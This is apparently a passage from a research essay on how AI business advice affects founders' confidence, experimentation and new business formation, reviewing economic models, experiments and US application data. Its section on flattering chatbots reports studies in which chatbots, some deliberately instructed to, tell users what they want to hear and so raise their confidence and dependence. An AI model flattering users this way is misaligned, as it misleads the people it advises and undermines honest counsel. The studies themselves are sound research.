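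The limited horizon matters less as it gets longer. Let *M* be the largest profit or loss possible in one period and *δ* the discount factor, the present value of a dollar received one period later. By the agent's own estimates, a different choice today could raise the firm's long-run value by at most

2*Mδ*^(*T* + 1)/(1 − *δ*)

If *δ* is 0.9, this is about 6.3 times *M* with a horizon of 10 periods, but only 0.09 times *M* with a horizon of 50.

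### Accurate forecasts and untried options

Neshenko and Ryall prove that such a market will eventually come arbitrarily close to a self-confirming equilibrium, in which two things are true:

- Each firm's choice is the best one according to its own AI's forecasts.
- The AI's forecasts are almost exactly right about what happens as a result of the firm's actual choices.

Forecasts for untried business models can still be badly wrong, because the firm collects evidence only about what it does. That evidence keeps confirming the forecasts about what it already does.

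Suppose a restaurant group's pizzerias each earn $100,000 a year, as its AI correctly forecasts. An Ethiopian restaurant on its next site would earn $160,000 a year if the format suited the town and $20,000 if it didn't, and the group would find out which within a year. The format does suit the town, but the AI initially gives this a 5% chance.

If the AI looks five years ahead and ignores discounting, it expects a pizzeria to earn $500,000. If *p* is the chance that the Ethiopian format suits the town, a trial should bring in 20 + 140*p* thousand dollars in the first year. The group can then keep the better format, so it expects 100 + 60*p* thousand in each of the next four years. The five-year total of 420 + 380*p* exceeds 500 only if *p* is above 21%. At 5%, the AI expects a trial to earn the group $61,000 less than a pizzeria, so it recommends another pizzeria. The pizzeria earns what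 the AI forecast, and the 5% estimate never changes. A ten-year horizon would lower the threshold to 12%, but the AI would have to look at least 26 years ahead to recommend a trial at 5%.

The group might still look innovative. A business model can include regular new products, so the pizzerias could change their menu every month. But the first use of a new business model becomes rare. Neshenko and Ryall don't prove how soon this happens or how much firms lose by it, though they think it can happen quickly.

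In their own example, customers pay more because the firms leave some options untried. Two firms face a market price of 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. Each firm can produce 22.5, 30 or 45 units, and its AI initially expects profits of 837, 778 and 534 respectively. Both therefore produce 22.5. Apart from random noise, the price is 55 and each firm earns about 1,013, so the AI has no reason to change its recommendation. Neither firm discovers that it could earn 1,125 by producing 30 while its rival stayed at 22.5.

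The two firms behave like a cartel without any agreement or threats. If both produced 30 units, the price would fall to 40. Together they would earn 225 less, but their customers would gain 787.5. An overconfident manager who expanded too much could therefore benefit the public, much as an overconfident founder could by opening a second pizzeria in a town with only one.

### Surprises and new business models

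Neshenko and Ryall study three cases. In the first, the AI's list of outcomes includes everything that could happen.

In the second, the market produces outcomes that were not on the list. Suppose the group's late-night pizzerias lose their licences because of noise, which its AI had never tracked. The AI adds this outcome to the list, revises its theories and starts learning again. The number of possible surprises is finite, so the market eventually settles into another self-confirming equilibrium. A surprise may lead the group to switch formats, but it adds no new format to the catalogue.

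In the third, a manager adds business models that the AI's catalogue didn't contain. Neshenko and Ryall first suppose that she keeps searching until none are left to find. Each discovery restarts the learning, and the market may settle into a better equilibrium than before.

In this version the manager also puts each new business model into practice. This is essential because the AI would go on recommending pizzerias if she only added the Ethiopian format to the catalogue with a 5% chance of success. In the restaurant example the format was already in the catalogue, so the group needed someone to order a trial rather than a new idea.

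### Why a profitable firm may leave its AI alone

Neshenko and Ryall then ask whether a manager would want to search at all. She doesn't know what she will find, but hopes for a business model that cuts costs. She should search if

*ηδ*^*d*(2*ω* − 1)*s*/(1 − *δ*) > *K* + *φ* + *η*(1 − *δ*^*d*)*V*

Here *η* is the chance that she finds one, *s* is the saving per period and *d* is the number of periods the market takes to settle again. *K* is the cost of the search, *φ* is the cost of disruption or retaliation by rivals, and *V* is the value of carrying on as before. The market returns to its profitable state with probability *ω* and otherwise becomes fiercely competitive.

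Suppose a restaurant group has a 50% chance of finding a way to save $200,000 a year. The market would take a year to settle and has an 80% chance of staying profitable. The discount factor is 0.9, and *K* and *φ* add up to $100,000. The left-hand side is then $540,000.

| Value of the existing business | Right-hand side | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $350,000 | Search |
| $10 million | $600,000 | Don't search |

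The more valuable group declines the same opportunity because it has more to lose while the market adjusts. Firms with cheap capital are more willing to search because waiting for the savings costs them less.

The size of this effect depends on the questionable assumption, in the formula's last term, that the firm earns nothing while the market adjusts. A group with 50 similar branches could try the new business model in just one. If only that branch's profits were at risk, the last term for the $10 million group would fall from $500,000 to $10,000, and that group would search too.

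But the formula also understates the loss from fierce competition. It subtracts only the value of the hoped-for saving, $2 million in this example, although Neshenko and Ryall describe profits falling to around zero. A group that expected to lose most of its $10 million would have a much stronger reason to leave its AI unchanged, even if customers would gain from the competition.

New firms don't have this reason to hold back, because they have no profitable business to protect. Neshenko and Ryall expect that entrepreneurs would have to supply even more of the new business models if established firms relied on AI. But their formal model has a fixed set of firms, so it leaves out the founders that step 5 is about. A calibrated founder might open the Ethiopian restaurant that the group had rejected.

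### What calibration on past choices misses

As Neshenko and Ryall point out, the AI agents in this model stop experimenting only when their initial beliefs imply that more experiments aren't worth the cost. The agents are therefore not too cautious by their own standards. The restaurant group's mistake is the 5% estimate, and less accurate forecasts for its pizzerias wouldn't correct it.

Calibration across all options is therefore a stricter test than calibration on past choices. Suppose the AI has rejected 200 formats after giving each a 5% chance of success. If ten of them would succeed, the AI is calibrated on these too. The group misses ten good formats, but it can't tell which they are, and trying all 200 would cost more than it gained. The town might still benefit from the trials if other founders could copy the successes, as in the ten-founder example. If 60 would succeed, the AI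 has badly underrated untried formats, even though its record on pizzerias would look just as good.

The group could check the estimates by trying some rejected formats chosen at random. If the 5% estimates were right, the chance of six or more successes in 20 trials would be about 1 in 3,000. The trials would have an expected cost of about $1.2 million over five years, though the group could first serve the food for a week in an existing branch.

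Neshenko and Ryall instead recommend regular reviews of the catalogue, triggered by signs such as persistent forecast errors. These reviews could detect a change in the market, but they wouldn't help a group in a self-confirming equilibrium, because its forecasts for its own restaurants are already accurate.

People also misjudge options they haven't tried. Neshenko and Ryall cite research by Repenning and Sterman on managers who invested too little in improving their processes because they learned only from what they had already done. A restaurateur who has run pizzerias for thirty years has no record of failed Ethiopian restaurants to learn from either. To decide whether AI would reduce dynamism, researchers would have to compare its errors about untried options with people's.

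Real AI systems can learn about such options from other firms' records. The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* describes a study suggesting that AI is beginning to predict new ventures' success better than people do. But researchers can check such forecasts only for ventures that launch.

Differences between AI systems would help too. If one restaurant group's AI gave the Ethiopian format a 25% chance, that group would try it. The others might learn from its success, since an AI in the model can record rivals' profits. The danger is greatest if every group uses the same AI with the same 5% estimate.

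Neshenko and Ryall give people a special role because they assume that only people can sense that something is missing from the catalogue and go looking for it. They call this their most controversial assumption, and accept that the human advantage may be temporary. AI systems produced original results in mathematics in 2026, which makes the assumption harder to defend. Those results may not carry over to restaurants, though, because a computer can check a proof, but a new kind of restaurant needs customers to test it.

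A weaker assumption would be enough for the model. Neshenko and Ryall note that a manager can add something useful simply because she knows different things from her AI. By the same reasoning, a second AI with a different catalogue could too.

### Beliefs that go against the data

In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) make a stronger claim for human judgement. They argue that innovators often hold beliefs that the existing data seem to refute, a mismatch they call "data-belief asymmetry", and then produce new data that prove them right.

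Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued that it was impossible because no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds. The physicist Lord Kelvin also dismissed the idea, and many attempts had failed, some fatally. Wilbur Wright wrote that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". He and his brother divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering. They studied how birds turned and why earlier machines had failed, and tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Their measurements showed that figures from the German pioneer Otto Lilienthal had overstated lift, and they designed their aircraft from the new data.

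This is a good account of how a theory can lead people to evidence that nobody had thought to collect, but it is weaker support for overconfidence. Felin and Holweg admit that they chose an example in which the unlikely belief turned out to be correct. Lilienthal also believed in flight and died attempting it. Felin and Holweg also admit that it is hard to tell beforehand which beliefs are delusions and which are ahead of their time.

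The Wrights did not need to overrate their chances either. Someone who gave powered flight a 5% chance could sensibly have built a wind tunnel, because the tunnel cost little compared with the value of success. Felin and Holweg measure the strength of a belief partly by how willing a person is to act on it, which makes a reasonable bet on a long shot look like a conviction that defies the evidence.

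*Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of short essays from a debate, contains the replies. Felipe Csaszar, a professor of strategy, answers that people also learn only from past experience. He expects AI to produce new ideas by searching huge numbers of combinations and by having several AI agents challenge one another's plans. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School adds that the Wright brothers built on 30 years of earlier research, and that most innovation recombines existing knowledge.

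Felin responds with a thought experiment about a language model trained on every scientific text available in 1633. He says it would reject Galileo's claim that the Earth moves around the Sun. But so would most scholars of the time, so the experiment compares a machine with an exceptional person. Galileo also had a telescope, while the language model has only texts. The agents in Neshenko and Ryall's model can collect new data, but they get stuck because they estimate that some tests aren't worth running.

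Felin cites a closer example from venture capital. A 2025 study by Bonelli found that investors who adopted AI-related tools favoured start-ups resembling past successes and were less likely to back the unusual ones that became rare, major successes. If most investors used such tools, fewer unusual start-ups would get the money to prove the forecasts wrong.

Firms may never delegate as completely as Neshenko and Ryall assume. The editors' introduction to the same journal issue, also called *Can AI Do Strategy?*, predicts that AI will enter strategy first where its performance is easiest to measure. A restaurant group with years of sales records for its pizzerias may let AI choose where to open the next one, while people still decide whether to open its first Ethiopian restaurant, because it has no sales records for that format.

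## AI advice and new business formation in practice

AI advice has made people more overconfident in some experiments and more moderate in others. Business entry has not fallen as AI has spread. Americans filed about 14% more business applications in March 2026 than in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But fewer of the applicants planned to pay wages, and nobody yet knows how many of the new businesses will last.

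### Managers who asked ChatGPT about Nvidia

In *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) showed about 300 managers a recent chart of the chipmaker Nvidia's share price and asked them to privately forecast the price a month ahead. Some managers then discussed the question with peers while others consulted ChatGPT, and everyone forecast again. The ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, and those who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20, according to Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*. Consulting ChatGPT made forecasts less accurate, while talking to peers made them more accurate.

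The accuracy result depends on Nvidia's share price in a single month. If the price had risen far enough, the optimists would have forecast more accurately. The shift towards optimism is firmer evidence, although no group revised its forecasts without consulting anyone. The researchers also treated forecasts with decimals as a sign of overconfidence, but some managers may have copied a figure from ChatGPT. Asking each manager for a range they were 80% sure of would have been a better test of overprecision.

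The version of ChatGPT in the experiment had no live market data, so it may have relied heavily on Nvidia's past rise. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models forecast that recent trends would continue, although individual shares tend to reverse. Their forecasts were too optimistic and their ranges too narrow. A restaurateur who asked such a model about a booming neighbourhood might become more confident that the boom would last.

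### Flattering chatbots

Chatbots also tend to agree with whoever is using them, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) found that 11 models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, people who received flattering replies were surer that they had been right in a personal conflict, less willing to repair it and more trusting of the chatbot.

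In the live chats reported by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) in a preprint of the same title, 800 people each discussed a real conflict with one of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to treat users' actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. People who chatted with the approving version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who chatted with the critical one. There was no neutral comparison group, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the approving version raising confidence and how much from the critical one lowering it.

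*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared decisions made with and without AI. In March 2026, 1,510 American adults each completed ten tasks from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill or dividing money between savings and shares. For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided in one of three ways: without AI, after about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after a similar chat with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. Both chatbots ran on either GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2.

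The ordinary chatbot was flattering, with 62% of its points supporting the user's leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap among people who decided alone. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected it to widen the gap. With the more flattering chatbot, 77% of the points were supportive and the gap was almost the same as among people who decided alone, so the extra flattery cancelled the moderating effect of the advice but didn't make people more extreme.

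These results conflict less than they seem to. Both studies found that a more flattering chatbot leaves people closer to their original view. Only Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no chatbot. Their tasks didn't ask people to judge their own past behaviour, and they accept that flattery may do more harm when a person's identity is at stake. The choice of model probably matters less, because the gap shrank by 0.18 standard deviations with GPT-4o and 0.24 with GPT-5.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

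The Nvidia result is also compatible with theirs. If a chatbot makes everyone $5 more optimistic, the gap between optimists and pessimists stays the same, so a study of that gap won't detect the change. The Nvidia experiment also compared ChatGPT with conversation among colleagues, and such conversation may be better than no advice.

Newer models still flatter users. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models, including those behind the leading chatbots of September 2026. Every model gave more supporting than opposing points on average, with no clear trend since 2024. The test covered only first replies, but a founder may discuss her plan for weeks.

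Her decision partly resembles both experiments. The plan is her own, so praise may be hard to resist, but it involves rents and prices that a chatbot could help her check. Better information might not improve her calibration. In tasks with a correct answer, advice from the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, but people also became more confident. Someone who goes from 60% accuracy and 70% confidence to 65% accuracy and 80% confidence is more accurate but worse calibrated.

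Moderating advice could even increase entry, because it also persuades some people who were leaning against starting a business. Suppose 100 people lean towards opening a restaurant and 900 lean against it. Without advice, 60 of the first group and 18 of the second open one, for a total of 78. If advice cuts the first number to 50 but doubles the second to 36, the total rises to 86.

### An AI adviser for Kenyan business owners

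In a field trial in Kenya, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave half of 640 existing small business owners a GPT-4-based adviser they could consult through WhatsApp (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*). The trial ran from May to November 2023 and included food and drink businesses, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. Four in five owners had never used generative AI.

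The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no clear average effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing well gained just over 15%, while those with weaker businesses did about 8% worse. Otis and colleagues found that the two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but chose different suggestions and carried them out differently.

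An owner who can't tell whether her own plan is good may also struggle to judge advice about it. But the trial measured business results, not owners' beliefs, so overconfidence may have had nothing to do with the difference. The participants had already opened their businesses, so the trial can't show whether advice would have stopped them from opening. It also used GPT-4, and current models are far more capable.

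### Can AI predict which ventures will succeed?

Frank advice about a founder's chances is useful only if the adviser can estimate them. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested this ability with the prediction tournament that the University of Michigan publicised. They asked 19 language models, 346 managers and three investors with business-school training to predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money.

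The forecasters worked from anonymous summaries of about 500 words. They made their predictions in late 2025 while the campaigns were still running, so the results could not have been in any model's training data. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ordering of the projects, and random guessing would average zero.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
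| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

With only 30 projects, the difference between the best model and the best investor is uncertain (*p* = 0.063), but the models' lead over the managers is much clearer. Picking the best of 19 models after seeing the results also exaggerates how well AI would do next time, although most versions of GPT-5 scored between 0.67 and 0.71.

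The tournament tested resolution, or how well models separate stronger projects from weaker ones, but not calibration. A model that gave every project twice its true chance of success would still rank them all correctly. The tournament also measured success by money raised, and a popular campaign may never become a profitable business.

A larger test used founders' career histories. Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025), in *VCBench*, gave nine models anonymous profiles of 9,000 founders, mostly American, and asked which would succeed. Success meant that the founder's company was sold or listed on the stock market for more than $500 million, or raised more than that from investors. By design, 810 of the founders, or 9%, had done so. The published accuracy rates imply roughly these totals for three of the models:

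| Model | Founders it picked | Successes among them | Successes it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65 | 35 | 775 |
| GPT-4o | 450 | 131 | 679 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4,440 | 560 | 250 |

More than half of GPT-5's picks succeeded, but an investor who backed only those picks would have turned away 96% of the founders who succeeded. Nye's argument depends on such rare successes, so this result seems to support step 5, the claim that calibrated decision-makers would make the economy less dynamic.

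The main fault is asking for a yes-or-no prediction. A model that estimates a founder's chance of success at 20% should predict that she will fail, but a calibrated investor would still back her if success would return ten times the stake. Researchers would need the models' probabilities as well as their picks to find out how calibrated AI would affect investment.

Most of the companies in the benchmark date from 2010 to 2018, so a model could have learned what happened to them, although removing names made the founders much harder to recognise. In the real market, only about 1.9% of comparable start-ups succeed on this scale, so a smaller share of each model's picks would succeed there than in the benchmark. Neither test included ordinary restaurants, where success means staying open at a profit.

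### Applications, employers and one-person firms

The quickest measure of new business formation in the United States is the number of applications for an Employer Identification Number, a tax number that partnerships, companies and all businesses with employees must have. Many people who work for themselves don't need one, so the count misses some one-person businesses. It also includes businesses that never open.

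Gallacher (2026), in *Firm Entry and AI Exposure*, compared seasonally adjusted monthly applications in 19 sectors. The table gives figures for four of those sectors and the total for all 19.

| Sector | October 2022 | March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 52,600 | 76,700 | +45.8% |
| Accommodation and food services | 23,400 | 26,800 | +14.3% |
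| Construction | 42,900 | 46,000 | +7.1% |
| Transportation and warehousing | 36,100 | 32,400 | −10.3% |
| All 19 sectors | 419,000 | 477,600 | +14.0% |

Applications from businesses that intend to hire have moved the other way. Gallacher's regressions imply these average changes when every sector counts equally:

| Type of application | Average change |
|---|---|
| All applications | +14% |
| Applications that the Census Bureau considers likely to lead to a business with employees | −12% |
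| Applications with a planned date for paying wages | −27% |

The growth therefore comes from people who don't expect to employ anyone, at least at first. Gallacher suggests AI may be helping founders work alone.

It is too early to count how many of the newest business applications led to businesses with employees. The Census Bureau's published counts stop at 2022, and more recent figures rely on predictions based on how earlier applicants behaved. If AI makes it easier to register a business that never hires anyone, those predictions will be too high.

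### Entry in industries that use AI more

Gallacher also found that applications grew faster in sectors whose work overlaps more with what AI can do. For each additional point on an index of exposure to AI, which runs from about −2 to 2, a sector's application growth was typically 15 percentage points higher. The link appeared briefly in early 2023, faded, and returned in the spring of 2024. Across 83 narrower industries, it was clear only when larger industries were weighted more heavily.

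Accommodation and food services don't fit the pattern. The sector has the second-lowest AI exposure of the 19, and Gallacher's regression implies that its applications should have fallen by about 4%, but they rose by 14.3%. Something other than AI exposure must explain most of that rise. Gallacher acknowledges that other trends could also explain some of the growth in the exposed sectors.

In *Prompted to Start*, Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) measured industries' exposure to AI using data on how people actually use it. They took the share of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that concerned each of about 19,000 work tasks, and used these shares to score occupations and then industries. After the release of ChatGPT, start-up formation rose by 20% in industries with high exposure relative to those with low exposure, and the effect grew over time.

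The new firms started smaller, but there were enough of them to raise total employment in new firms by 7% and average earnings by 5%, again relative to less exposed industries. These comparisons can't show how much AI changed entry in the whole economy, because we don't know what would have happened in the less exposed industries without it. The conversations also date from December 2024, so an earlier boom in software start-ups could have raised the software industry's measured exposure. Older exposure measures rank industries similarly, which makes this less of a concern.

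Two of their findings suggest that AI made it cheaper to start a business. Many of the new businesses were in regions with little venture capital, and founders emphasized technical skills more and raising money less when describing themselves. Founders also tended to come from growing companies and didn't seem to take pay cuts, so job losses probably don't explain the increase.

More new businesses don't necessarily mean more variety. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (Lu, Zhao and Zheng, 2026) cites an analysis by Cheng and Gao of 291,314 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people announce new products. After ChatGPT's release, the share of distinctive launches fell from 25% to 16%. At those rates, total launches would have to rise by 56% to keep the number of distinctive ones the same, and the launches that weren't distinctive would add little to what other founders can learn.

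### Lower costs or changed beliefs

A rise in the number of new businesses doesn't show that AI has made founders more overconfident, because AI can also make starting a business cheaper. A founder can use it to build a website, write advertisements or do her bookkeeping. When a business costs less to start, it is worth trying with a lower chance of success.

Suppose 400 people are considering a business that returns $250,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. They fall into four groups of 100, with success chances of 12%, 25%, 35% and 50%. If the business costs $100,000, it is worth starting when the chance of success is above 40%. If AI cuts the cost to $50,000, that threshold falls to 20%. Overconfident founders overestimate their chance by ten percentage points.

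| Cost of starting | Overconfident founders | Calibrated founders |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 200 start; 43% succeed | 100 start; 50% succeed |
| $50,000 | 400 start; 31% succeed | 300 start; 37% succeed |

If AI halves the cost of starting a business and also corrects everyone's beliefs, entry rises from 200 to 300 and the success rate falls from 43% to 37%. Better calibration keeps out 100 people who would otherwise have started at the lower cost, but an observer who saw only the changes in entry and success rate might conclude that AI had made founders more reckless.

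AI could also help weak business plans get further without changing their chances of success. Lu and colleagues warn that invented facts in AI-written market research can make an idea look objectively sound and leave a founder feeling ready when she isn't. A polished plan may also persuade a lender. Lu and colleagues cite a survey in which 47% of people who founded businesses in 2024 had used generative AI, more than double the share for 2023, so even a small effect on judgement could matter.

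A trial could separate the effect of lower costs from that of changed beliefs by randomly dividing would-be founders into four groups. One would get AI help with practical tasks but no opinion of the plan, another would get an AI estimate of the plan's chances but no practical help, a third would get both, and a fourth would get neither. Before and after, researchers would ask everyone what they expected the business to cost, how likely they thought it was to succeed, and the lowest chance of success they would accept. They would then record who started a business and how it performed. If practical help increased entry while forecasts stayed the same, lower costs would be the likely reason. If forecasts rose but results didn't improve, AI would have increased overconfidence.

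Existing records could give a partial answer sooner. Researchers could match applicants' hiring forecasts to results, as Dinlersoz and Ma did, and compare the size of the errors before and after 2022, and between applicants who had consulted AI and those who hadn't. The errors would be more informative than the forecasts, because a founder may sensibly plan to hire fewer people if AI can do some of the work.

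Restaurants would be a good place to look for an effect of AI advice on entrepreneurs' beliefs, since a chatbot can discuss a restaurateur's chances but does little to reduce the cost of rent or ovens. There is no sign in the 14.3% rise in accommodation and food applications that AI advice has discouraged people from opening restaurants. But that figure includes hotels, and it doesn't show how many applicants asked a chatbot about their plans or what they learned.
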